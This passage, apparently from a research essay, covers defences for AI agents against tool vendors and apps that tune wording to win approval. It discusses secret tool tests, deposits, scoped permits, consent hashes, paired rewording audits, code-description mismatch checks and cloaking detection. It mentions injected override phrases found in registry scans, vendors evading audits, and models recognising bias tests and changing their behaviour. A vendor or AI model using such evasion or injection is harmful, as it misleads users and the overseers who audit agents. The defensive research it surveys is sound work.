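Google has built a similar check into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic receives a summary of the action but none of the web page that may have prompted it. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the agent but argues that its task is also simpler. The post gives no error rates. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's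 auto browse feature.

### Making false claims unprofitable

Even when every vendor fills in the same form, dishonest ones can inflate their numbers. A registry can discourage this by running each tool and publishing what it returned. *Toolflation* showed that such tests are cheap, but a vendor could change its tool soon after a test.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check for such changes. When a registry accepts a tool, it sends the tool up to 512 test inputs and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret selection of those inputs and refuses the tool if the answers no longer match. The selection is secret because a vendor that knew the test inputs could answer those correctly and cheat on the rest.

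Suppose a tool normally gives the same answer to the same input, and its vendor alters it so that only a share ρ of the answers stay correct. The chance that it passes m randomly chosen tests is about

ρ^m.

A tool that is still right 95 percent of the time has about a 19 percent chance of passing 32 tests in a row, and about a 4 percent chance of passing 64.

The researchers gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with versions that returned altered values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 when the check used all its stored inputs. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes didn't affect any of the stored answers. The agent appeared to complete every task with or without the check, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

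Legitimate tools change too. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on 59 real tools for eleven weeks, and 7 gave different answers although their version numbers hadn't changed. Three of these were weather tools with updated content, and none of the changes suggested malice. A registry that refused every changed tool would therefore wrongly refuse some legitimate ones, and it would have to record new answers after each legitimate update.

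Answers also don't show what a tool does with the data it receives. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes software that runs a server in an isolated container and logs the files the server opens and the network connections it makes. A registry could compare this log with the access the vendor declared. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes that registries publish such evidence, including which outside services a server contacts. The evidence could expose a weather tool that sends locations to an advertiser, but only if the registry can run the tool's code. It couldn't test the travel company's server this way, because the company runs that server on its own computers.

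Registries could also use records of how tools perform in ordinary use. *Diviner* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in large computer networks, records each tool's successes and failures and uses them to guide later choices. It works inside one organisation, but a public registry that accepted such reports from anyone would have to deal with fake ones from vendors.

A bad record deters a vendor only if the vendor can't escape it. The official MCP registry checks who owns a server's name, but the protocol doesn't require an agent to confirm who provides a tool before calling it. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested five models and found that a model's own caution is no substitute for that confirmation. Verifying domains also doesn't stop a company from buying a new one to escape its record.

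*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller that can cheat once and start again under a new name. Suppose the travel company's reputation is worth $50,000 in future profit, and a fresh start would be worth $40,000 after setup costs. The company gains by cheating if doing so brings in more than $10,000. If a fresh start were worth only $5,000, cheating would have to bring in more than $45,000. The model therefore supports making identities expensive to replace, or requiring a deposit that sellers lose if they cheat.

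Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working deposit system for companies that run agents, rather than for requesters. A company makes a promise that software can check, such as that its agent will email only people on a given list, and deposits money to back it. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of what the agent does. A user who finds a violation files a claim with a small bond of her own, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the claim is right, she gets a fixed payment from the deposit. If the company doesn't produce the record within three days, she wins automatically.

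In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system flagged 63.6 percent of the runs that contained a violation. This rose to 79.8 percent when the researchers had some of the agents keep clearer records, for example of what the user had agreed to. The system also raised false alarms in about 7 percent of the runs without a violation. The records cost less than a cent per session in transaction fees.

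A company that knew how to make its own agent break a promise could exploit the system by claiming its deposit back before a real user could claim it. Requesters could also exploit it by making only promises that are easy to keep.

The less often violations are detected, the larger the deposit must be. If a company would earn $4,000 by misusing calendars and would lose its deposit 80 percent of the time, a deposit of $5,000 cancels the expected gain. If it would be caught only 5 percent of the time, the deposit would need to be $80,000. Deposits are therefore a reasonable defence against a false claim about a 30-day forecast, but a poor one against the secret resale of appointments.

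A registry can also remove a tool. The MCP Registry's maintainers remove servers that don't work and servers whose descriptions are full of marketing copy unrelated to what the software does. They keep low-quality and buggy servers, even ones with security flaws. A removed server's listing stays readable with the status "deleted", and the people who run directories built on the registry decide whether to drop it. Many of the servers in Afsar's sample failed to start, which suggests that broken tools often stay listed until someone complains.

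### Who pays for verification

The *Toolflation* tests cost about 1.5 cents per run. At that price, checking one tool with 512 inputs would cost about $7.60, or roughly $2,800 a year if the registry did it daily. A travel company could easily afford this, but someone who shares a free tool probably couldn't. If the registry paid instead, it would need income, and a commission on bookings would tempt it to be lenient.

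The cost also weakens the argument that good vendors will prove their claims and buyers can distrust the rest, because that argument assumes proof is free. When proof is expensive, a developer may not provide it simply because they can't afford it, and an agent that avoids every unverified tool will wrongly refuse some good ones.

One such dispute concerns Android, Google's phone system. Google is making app developers verify their identities, and *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the requirement expands worldwide in January 2027. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay a fee, show government identification and register with Google before they can share an app, even with friends.

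Google lets students and hobbyists share apps with up to 20 devices without a fee or government identification, and experienced users can still install unverified apps by a longer route, according to *Android developer verification* on the Android Developers' Blog. But developers can face burdens beyond the fee. According to Simons (2026), in *New Play Store requirements force app developers to publish their addresses online*, a separate rule makes even solo developers who offer apps in Europe and the UK disclose a phone number and physical address. They can't use a PO box, and at least one was considering renting an office.

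Registries for agents could avoid much of this by matching the checks to the risk. A hobbyist's unit converter that reads no private data could stay listed without verification, while a tool that handles calendars or payments would need a verified owner and regular tests. Small developers building travel apps would still face the full cost of these checks, which a registry could subsidise to protect competition. Dishonest vendors would have a reason to start in the low-risk group and ask for more access later, so the registry would have to run the stricter checks whenever a tool requested new access.

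### Limiting the damage of a wrong yes

An agent will still approve some requests it should refuse, and the harm depends on how much each approval allows. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a digital permit for each tool. The permit names the tool, restricts the inputs it can receive, specifies whether it may read, write or run something, and sets an expiry time. Before every call, software outside the language model checks that the permit is valid and covers the call. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes similar permits that can also require a person's approval, and software that refuses anything ambiguous by default.

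A permit might give the travel app one hour to read which days in March are free. The wording of the app's next message could not extend the permit, because the software that enforces it doesn't read the message. An expiry time would also keep "Always allow" from lasting indefinitely. For data, though, limiting what the app can read matters more than limiting how long it has access, since the app can keep whatever it has copied.

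Chrome's designers planned to give the agent narrow permissions for each browsing task. The agent could read one set of websites, and click and type on a smaller set. The first version tracked only the smaller set. Parker reports that the team expected to adjust the limits after seeing how much they got in users' way.

Requesters would probably respond to narrow permits by asking more often or splitting a large request into small ones. The software that issues permits should therefore keep a running total of what each app has received.

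The agent can ask the user about the few decisions that could do serious harm. Chrome's agent is designed to pause before making a purchase or payment, sending a message, or signing in with a saved password. The question has to reach the user through a channel that neither the requester nor the agent controls, for the same reason that Zhang and Yang's gatekeeper had to confirm consent from the owner's own account. Such questions also have to be rare, because people who see dozens of prompts stop reading them.

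Even a careful user can't decide well if the prompt is misleading. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that the agent often writes the summary that the user approves, so an agent that has fallen for a trick can pass the trick on. Weng calls the missing protection *consent integrity* and gives it four conditions:

1. Trusted software describes the action from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
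2. The description includes everything that matters for security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it.
4. The approval covers only that exact action.

The fourth condition uses a *hash*, a short code that software computes from the action's full details. If any detail, such as the recipient, changes after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the action doesn't run. Hua and colleagues' records likewise tie each approval to one tool call and its exact inputs.

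Weng built the hash check and the software that analyses and describes actions. Weng assumed that the channel is protected and that every action passes through the software, and a finished product would have to guarantee both.

On a public collection of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, the software flagged 90 percent and let the rest through as harmless. For most of the commands it flagged, it reported only that it couldn't determine what they would do. It also couldn't determine what 87 percent of 28,798 everyday commands would do, so a user would soon have learned to click yes. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. Weng didn't test whether people understand the descriptions.

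A calendar request should be easier to describe than a computer command because it consists of a recipient, a range of dates and a list of fields. Consent integrity is therefore more promising for releasing data than Weng's results for commands suggest, though this would need testing. A requester could still hide a sensitive item in a long but accurate list.

### The Lisbon request under the combined design

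Nobody has tested all these defences together, but the Lisbon trip shows how they could work together. The woman asks for three days in Lisbon in March. Her assistant gets a shuffled list of travel apps from the registry, with fields in place of sales copy. Ordinary software drops the apps that don't cover Lisbon, and the assistant chooses among the rest by price, test results and the data they require. Writing "world-class" in its listing doesn't help the company that did so, because the assistant never sees the phrase.

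The chosen app then asks for her calendar "to avoid clashes". A separate approver sees her original message and the proposed action, which is to send every March appointment to the travel company. It doesn't see the app's reason. It refuses because booking a trip doesn't require the titles of her meetings, and suggests sending her free days instead. The assistant works these out on her laptop and sends the app only a list of dates.

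Suppose the app finds a cheap flight, then stops with a message that it can't continue without the full calendar. The registry has a record of the app completing test bookings with only free dates, so the assistant can treat the full calendar as optional and go to the next app. Without that record, the assistant could ask her. Her phone would show the company's verified name and how many appointments it would receive, with their titles and locations, in words the company didn't write.

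Before the assistant pays, the user gets one more prompt showing the airline, the dates and the €180 fare. Her approval covers only that payment. If the app then raises the fare to €210, the hash of the payment details no longer matches the one she approved, and the payment fails.

The design has a drawback for her too. If she had a meeting in Lisbon, the app couldn't suggest a hotel nearby unless she mentioned the meeting. The company also now has a list of the days she is free, which it could keep or sell without any of these defences detecting it. But it doesn't have the names of the people she is meeting, and it couldn't have got them by rewording the request.

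## How to audit for tuned requests

A gatekeeper agent with all these defences could still approve requests because of their wording. An audit for this has five steps, and no single organisation has enough access to do all of them well.

| Step | Who can run it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reword requests and compare decisions | Agent developer or deploying organisation; a registry or outside researcher for public listings | The original requests, and the agent as users run it |
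| Compare claims with behaviour | Registry; outside researcher if the code is public | The tool's code, or permission to run the tool |
| Re-review random approvals | Deploying organisation; agent developer if users allow it | Records of approvals and of what each user asked for |
| Watch trends | Registry for listings; agent developer for choices and approvals | Dated copies of listings and dated logs of decisions |
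| Compare what reviewers and agents receive | Registry and agent developer together | The exact text that each received |

An outside researcher can audit a private request, such as the travel app's request for calendar access, only if the user or the assistant's developer shares the record.

### Same request, two wordings

In a *paired rewording test*, an auditor sends an agent the same request in two wordings and compares the decisions. One wording is the requester's own, and the other is a neutral version written by the auditor. The user's message, what the app does and the data it requests stay the same.

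Suppose an auditor takes 200 requests from an agent's log, and the agent decides as follows.

| | Approves neutral wording | Refuses neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Approves original wording | 130 | 24 |
| Refuses original wording | 6 | 40 |

The agent approves 154 of the original requests (77 percent) and 136 of the neutral ones (68 percent), so the requesters' wording raises the approval rate by a net 9 percentage points.

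To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor ignores the 170 pairs in which the decision stayed the same. If wording made no difference overall, the other 30 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8.

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about once in 1,000 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift runs from about 4 to 14 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure that wording mattered but can't say precisely how much.

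The shift doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because some of the 24 requests may have been good ones that the agent would have refused by mistake in the neutral wording. Someone who knows what the user wanted should therefore judge the 30 requests on which the decision changed, which is much less work than judging all 200. The agent has a problem if 20 of the 24 are false approvals, but if only two are, the requesters' wording mostly helped.

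A net shift of zero can be misleading too. If 15 decisions had changed in each direction, the McNemar statistic would be 0 despite the 30 changes. Agents sometimes answer the same request differently on different runs, so the auditor should also send some requests twice with identical wording. If only two in 200 decisions change between these identical requests, the wording caused most of the 30 changes.

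The neutral version of the request is the hardest part to get right. If it leaves out a fact, such as which days the app needs, the agent may refuse for lack of information. A second person should check that the original and neutral versions make the same claims, and the two should be about the same length. The auditor should decide in advance how to handle false claims. Repeating a false claim in the neutral version measures the effect of style alone, while correcting it also measures the effect of the lie. Testing one neutral version with the false claim and one with the correction separates the two effects.

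Wang's experiments on praise are a good template for an audit. Before reading any results, Wang required both models to pass three checks. In one, the listing under test stated a capability that the task needed, and its rival offered a worse one. A model that didn't favour the better tool in this check would have been unsuitable for measuring subtler effects. Wang also reported the smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect. By the same method, an audit of 200 pairs in which 15 percent of decisions change can reliably detect a net shift of about 8 percentage points. If a smaller audit finds no effect, that is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

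Paired tests can also go wrong when the model recognises them as tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending five models 40,726 requests, with applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. When a model saw four copies of an application side by side, it ranked them all equal every time, whether they differed only in the name or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked to say in their own words what such requests were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the applications varied in quality. An auditor testing wording should therefore send the two versions in separate sessions, among ordinary requests, so that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

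Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size to test whether their method would find them. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, but could not distinguish the smallest planted biases from zero. An auditor of wording can test their own method the same way by including some pairs with a known effect.

In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the rating gap between Black and white applicants by 0.32 points, but the researchers had compared different applications under each wording. When they compared the same applications, the shift shrank to 0.01. If half of a pair fails to run in a rewording test, the auditor should therefore drop the other half too.

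A result for 200 requests from many apps describes the agent's behavior. To accuse the travel company of anything, the auditor would need many pairs from the company's app and a shift clearly larger than the one for similar apps.

### Comparing claims with code

A rewording test shows whether wording changes an agent's decisions, but not whether the text is true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DCIChecker, a program that compares tools' descriptions with their code.

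The program collects the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. It follows calls to helper functions up to three levels deep and lists sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the code with the tool's description using two prompts, one about whether they agree and one about whether they conflict. If the two answers contradict each other, the model gets a third prompt to weigh both explanations and decide.

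The researchers used two prompts, one about agreement and one about conflict, because the model tended to agree with whichever question they asked. In a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, the prompt about agreement found only 47 percent of the mismatches. The prompt about conflict found all of them, but 21 percent of its alarms were false. The combined method found 97.5 percent, and 4 percent of its alarms were false.

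The 97.5 percent figure is probably too high, because the program had flagged half the tools in the sample but only 11 percent of all the tools it judged. It had wrongly passed 5 of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full study. It would have correctly found about 1,830, or 83 percent of all mismatches. Because this estimate rests on five errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 94 percent.

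The full study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93 percent, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description. In the most common type of mismatch, 35 percent of cases, the tool's description included something the code didn't do. About a quarter involved undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere.

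Some of these mismatches would matter a great deal to a gatekeeper agent. According to one tool's description, the user would have to approve an order before it went to a financial exchange, but the code submitted the order directly. A PDF converter described as local uploaded the file to an outside service. A third tool, described as providing weather forecasts, fetched exchange rates.

Just 183 servers, each with three or more mismatched tools, accounted for 60 percent of the mismatches, so a registry could fix a lot by starting with them. However, the method requires the tool's code, so for a remote tool like the travel app, the registry has to run the tool and compare the results with the claims.

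Searching listings for suspicious phrases takes much less work but finds much less. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) scanned tool descriptions in four registries for phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions and for labels meant to grab its attention. They flagged only 18 servers. Most were demonstrations of the problem, including some that their developers had deliberately made vulnerable for teaching. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) ran a similar search in August 2026 and flagged none of the 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry.

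Crude prompt injection therefore seems rare in public listings. Neither scan looked for praise or misleading claims. Both would also have missed injected instructions in unusual wording, and text that a server sends only after an agent calls it.

Auditors also need to check the results of an automated scan. Kraishan inspected 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, across several kinds of security fault, and judged only 56 percent of them real. For one kind of fault, the figure was 17 percent. An auditor who published the raw counts would have wrongly accused many developers.

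### Re-reviewing random approvals

Auditing a random sample of approvals gives each one the same chance of review. An auditor who examines only suspicious approvals will miss those that look harmless because the request was worded well.

If reviewers pick 100 approvals at random and find 3 false ones, the estimated rate of false approvals is 3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.5 percent. For an agent that approves 10,000 requests a month, that means between about 60 and 850 false approvals, which is too wide a range to tell whether last month's fix worked. If the same rate held in a sample of 1,000, the interval would shrink to between about 2 and 4.3 percent. Even a sample of 100 with no false approvals would leave a true rate of 3 percent quite possible.

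The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. People who saw a log of earlier events approved 39, and those who saw the same facts in the study's own format, designed around consequences, approved 29. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from having more information. Reviewers should therefore see the app's request together with the user's original request and what the app had already received.

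Auditors will also reject some good requests. With the best format, people in the experiment refused about 14 percent of the legitimate ones. If auditors were equally strict with 100 approvals, 3 of which were bad, they would catch about two of the 3 and wrongly reject about 14 of the other 97. They would report a rate of 16 percent instead of 3. Professional auditors with more time would presumably do better, but when bad approvals are rare, even a few wrong rejections greatly inflate the estimate. A second reviewer should check every approval that the first rejects, and the user should settle doubtful cases if possible.

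The deploying organisation is in the best position to run the audit, since it can ask its own users. It should sample data releases more heavily than choices of weather tool, because users can't undo a release, and then weight the results when it estimates an overall rate. It should also re-review a sample of refusals, since otherwise an agent could improve its score by refusing more.

Random re-review measures false approvals from every cause. The auditor can then run the rewording test on those approvals to find out which depended on wording.

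### Watching for trends

A registry that keeps old copies of its listings can watch for claim inflation. It can count the types of data that each listing promises and compare them with test results, as Tang and colleagues did in their simulated markets, using a language model to count. When a second model from another company checked a sample, at least 97 percent of its decisions about whether a description promised a given type of data matched the first model's.

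The count of unsupported claims could serve as an early warning. In each of the four markets where buyers' success collapsed, the count rose above the highest level seen in any of the milder markets. It did so within the first three rewrites, either before buyers' success first fell or at the same time. But the sellers in all four markets used the same model, and nobody has shown that this threshold would work elsewhere.

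A second sign is growing similarity between rivals' listings. Auditors can measure this by dividing the number of words two listings share by the total number of distinct words across the two. In the collapsed markets, the average for all pairs rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The agent's developer can also track how often agents choose the tool at the top of the list. With ten tools in random order, the first should get about 10 percent of the picks if position doesn't matter. In the milder markets, it got between 8 and 25 percent. A much higher share suggests that agents can no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions.

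In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found 861 servers in the official registry whose descriptions stated how many tools they offered. Over 89 days, the stated number rose 248 times and fell 17 times. The increases may be honest, since developers do add tools, but Bharti didn't check the counts against what the servers offered. A registry therefore needs test results as well as counts of claims.

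The trend that bears most directly on tuned requests is a rising approval rate for an app that hasn't changed what it does or asks for. It has several possible causes. The app may have found better wording, but the developer may also have updated the agent, or the app may have attracted users who are happier to share data. If the developer has kept old requests and an old version of the agent, it can run each set of requests on each version. Here are some invented results for the travel app:

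| | January's agent | June's agent |
|---|---|---|
| January's requests | 60% | 62% |
| June's requests | 73% | 75% |

The approval rate rose from 60 percent in January to 75 percent in June. Changing only the agent explains 2 points of the increase, and changing only the requests explains the other 13. The developer should then rerun June's requests with January's wording, keeping everything else in them the same, to see how much of the 13 points comes from the wording and how much from a change in users.

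### What reviewers and agents receive

The first four steps are of little use if agents receive different text from what auditors examined. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries. If they differ, the vendor might be cloaking or might just have updated the tool.

Auditors can't use the official MCP registry to determine which version of a tool's description agents see. According to Kraishan, the registry's records hold a short description of each server but none of the descriptions of individual tools, which agents fetch from the server. A vendor can therefore rewrite its tool descriptions without leaving a trace in the registry.

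An agent's developer can close much of this gap with hashes. The agent's software would record the hash of every tool description it receives, and the registry would publish the hash of the version it approved. If the two differ, the agent could treat the tool as unreviewed. The comparison takes very little compute and reveals no private data, but it works only for text that should be the same for everyone, so it can't check a request that an app writes for each user.

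When text varies for legitimate reasons, the auditor needs to know how much variation is normal. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ads for Agents*, which tested whether MCP servers choose ads to suit a user's query. They sent each query several times, 15 minutes apart, and found that the ads hardly changed. When they changed only the query's intent, for example by adding a wish to buy, the overlap between the two sets of ads fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor looking for cloaking could use the same design but vary who seems to be asking, by sending identical queries from the registry's known address and from an ordinary user's.

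Servers often change after approval, though most changes are probably innocent. Kraishan studied 8,900 servers that had published more than one version and found that 40.6 percent had changed something without changing the identifiers that users rely on. Most of these had only rewritten their descriptions. The 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their registered name are more worrying, because an agent's data then goes somewhere new without warning. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

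Past changes may be a poor guide to which listings a registry with limited staff should re-review. Bharti tested re-reviewing the servers that had changed most often, with enough staff time to re-check 5 percent of all servers. This caught only about 20 percent of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed. Only 5 percent of servers had ever changed their descriptions, so the ranking gave little information about the rest. About half of all description changes also occurred on servers that had joined after the ranking.

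Bharti recommends re-reviewing a description whenever its hash changes, which would have meant about 39 reviews a day by July 2026. A regular sweep of the whole registry would cover new entries and anything the hash checks missed. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 reviews a day and a monthly one about 630. Either is feasible only if software does most of the reviewing.

The reviewer's copy of a description can also be out of date. Bharti's scanner had 747 current verdicts, about 4 percent of the total, on descriptions the registry no longer published. In about half of these, the text had changed before the scanner judged it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

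### Strategic or careless?

When an audit finds a misleading listing, the first explanation should usually be careless documentation rather than intent to mislead, because carelessness is so common. Developers forget to update a description, or describe a feature they never finished. Wang and colleagues saw each server only once, so they couldn't tell which descriptions had been wrong from the start and which had become outdated after a code update.

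One useful clue is whether a vendor's errors mostly oversell its tools. A careless developer will omit some useful features as well as promise some that don't exist, while a vendor that tunes for approval has no reason to undersell. But unfinished features also produce overclaims, so an auditor should compare the vendor's errors with those of similar tools and not expect an even split. Repetition of the same kind of error is a weaker clue. Shi and colleagues found that when a server had several mismatched tools, about two-thirds of the mismatches were of that server's most common type. They suggest that developers reuse the same templates and habits, which would produce a consistent pattern even if nobody was tuning for approval.

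The timing of changes to a listing is stronger evidence of tuning. If a real listing repeatedly dropped a false claim and restored it when sales fell, as the contact database's listing did in the simulated markets, forgetfulness would be an unlikely cause. Publishing many variants in quick succession and keeping whichever wins approval also suggests tuning, though the vendor may be testing honest descriptions. A server that sends reviewers one text and agents another is even more suspicious, once the auditor has ruled out an update or a regional version.

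The registry can also report the error to the vendor and check how the description changes. A careless vendor will probably correct it, while a strategic one may replace it with a different claim that has the same effect. This test is slow and not always conclusive. Bharti found no sign that vendors changed their descriptions more often after a public warning, but the vendors may not have seen the warnings. Bharti also notes that a changed hash doesn't show whether the edit was a correction, a rebranding or an attempt at evasion, so someone has to read the new text and test the tool again.

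The registry can correct or hide a misleading listing without settling the question, which matters mainly when it decides whether to suspend the vendor.

### Audits become targets

Any audit that affects approval gives requesters something new to tune for. If a registry publishes its list of suspicious phrases, a vendor can check its own text against the list and reword any matches. If the registry publishes a limit on how much wording may shift an agent's decisions, a vendor with access to the same model can run the rewording test and stop just below the limit. That might be an improvement, since the limit would still restrain the vendor, but only if the test measures what matters to users.

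The same problem arises with tests of what a tool does. Selecting the test inputs secretly, as Chen and colleagues do, helps at first, but a vendor that runs a tool on its own computers sees every input the registry sends. If the registry used a random 32 of 512 stored inputs each week, the share of inputs that the vendor had not yet seen after *t* weeks would average

(1 − 32/512)^t.

After 11 weeks the vendor would have seen about half of the inputs, and after a year more than 96 percent. It would still have to pick them out of ordinary traffic, which would be easy if they all came from the registry's known address.

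The registry should therefore keep replacing its tests as well as hiding them. For a weather tool, it can ask about a new town each time and compare the answer with an independent forecast. For the rewording test, an auditor can draw new requests from last month's log and have different people write the neutral versions. The tests should look like ordinary use and come from ordinary accounts. Vendors then gain little from learning the answers to old tests, and may find it easiest to pass by making the tool work.

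Secret tests can be unfair to honest vendors, who need to know why they failed. A registry can show a vendor the test it failed and then retire that test. It can also publish its retired tests, methods, sample sizes and error rates so that outside researchers can check the scoring. Because the registry may earn money from the tools it approves, an independent auditor should hold some of the current tests.

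### What nobody has measured

No published audit has measured how often wording changes agents' decisions in ordinary use. The experiments on praise used listings that researchers had written or chosen. The studies of real registries measured the content of the text, how often it changed and whether it matched the code, but not what agents did after reading it.

The closest study is by Pouryousef and colleagues, who examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57 percent. When they called tools that only read information, 226 servers returned ads, and only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads had an explicit "sponsored" label. These ads were real commercial text from live services, aimed at agents. But the researchers sent the queries themselves, so they couldn't see whether users' agents preferred the advertised products or passed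 the few labels on to them. They also couldn't examine another 159,724 servers that required credentials.

There is no published rate of false approvals for data and permission requests like the travel app's, and no record of how such requests have changed as apps learned from refusals. The companies that run the most popular agents could start to fill this gap by rewording a sample of real requests in plainer language, with their users' permission, and publishing how many decisions changed.
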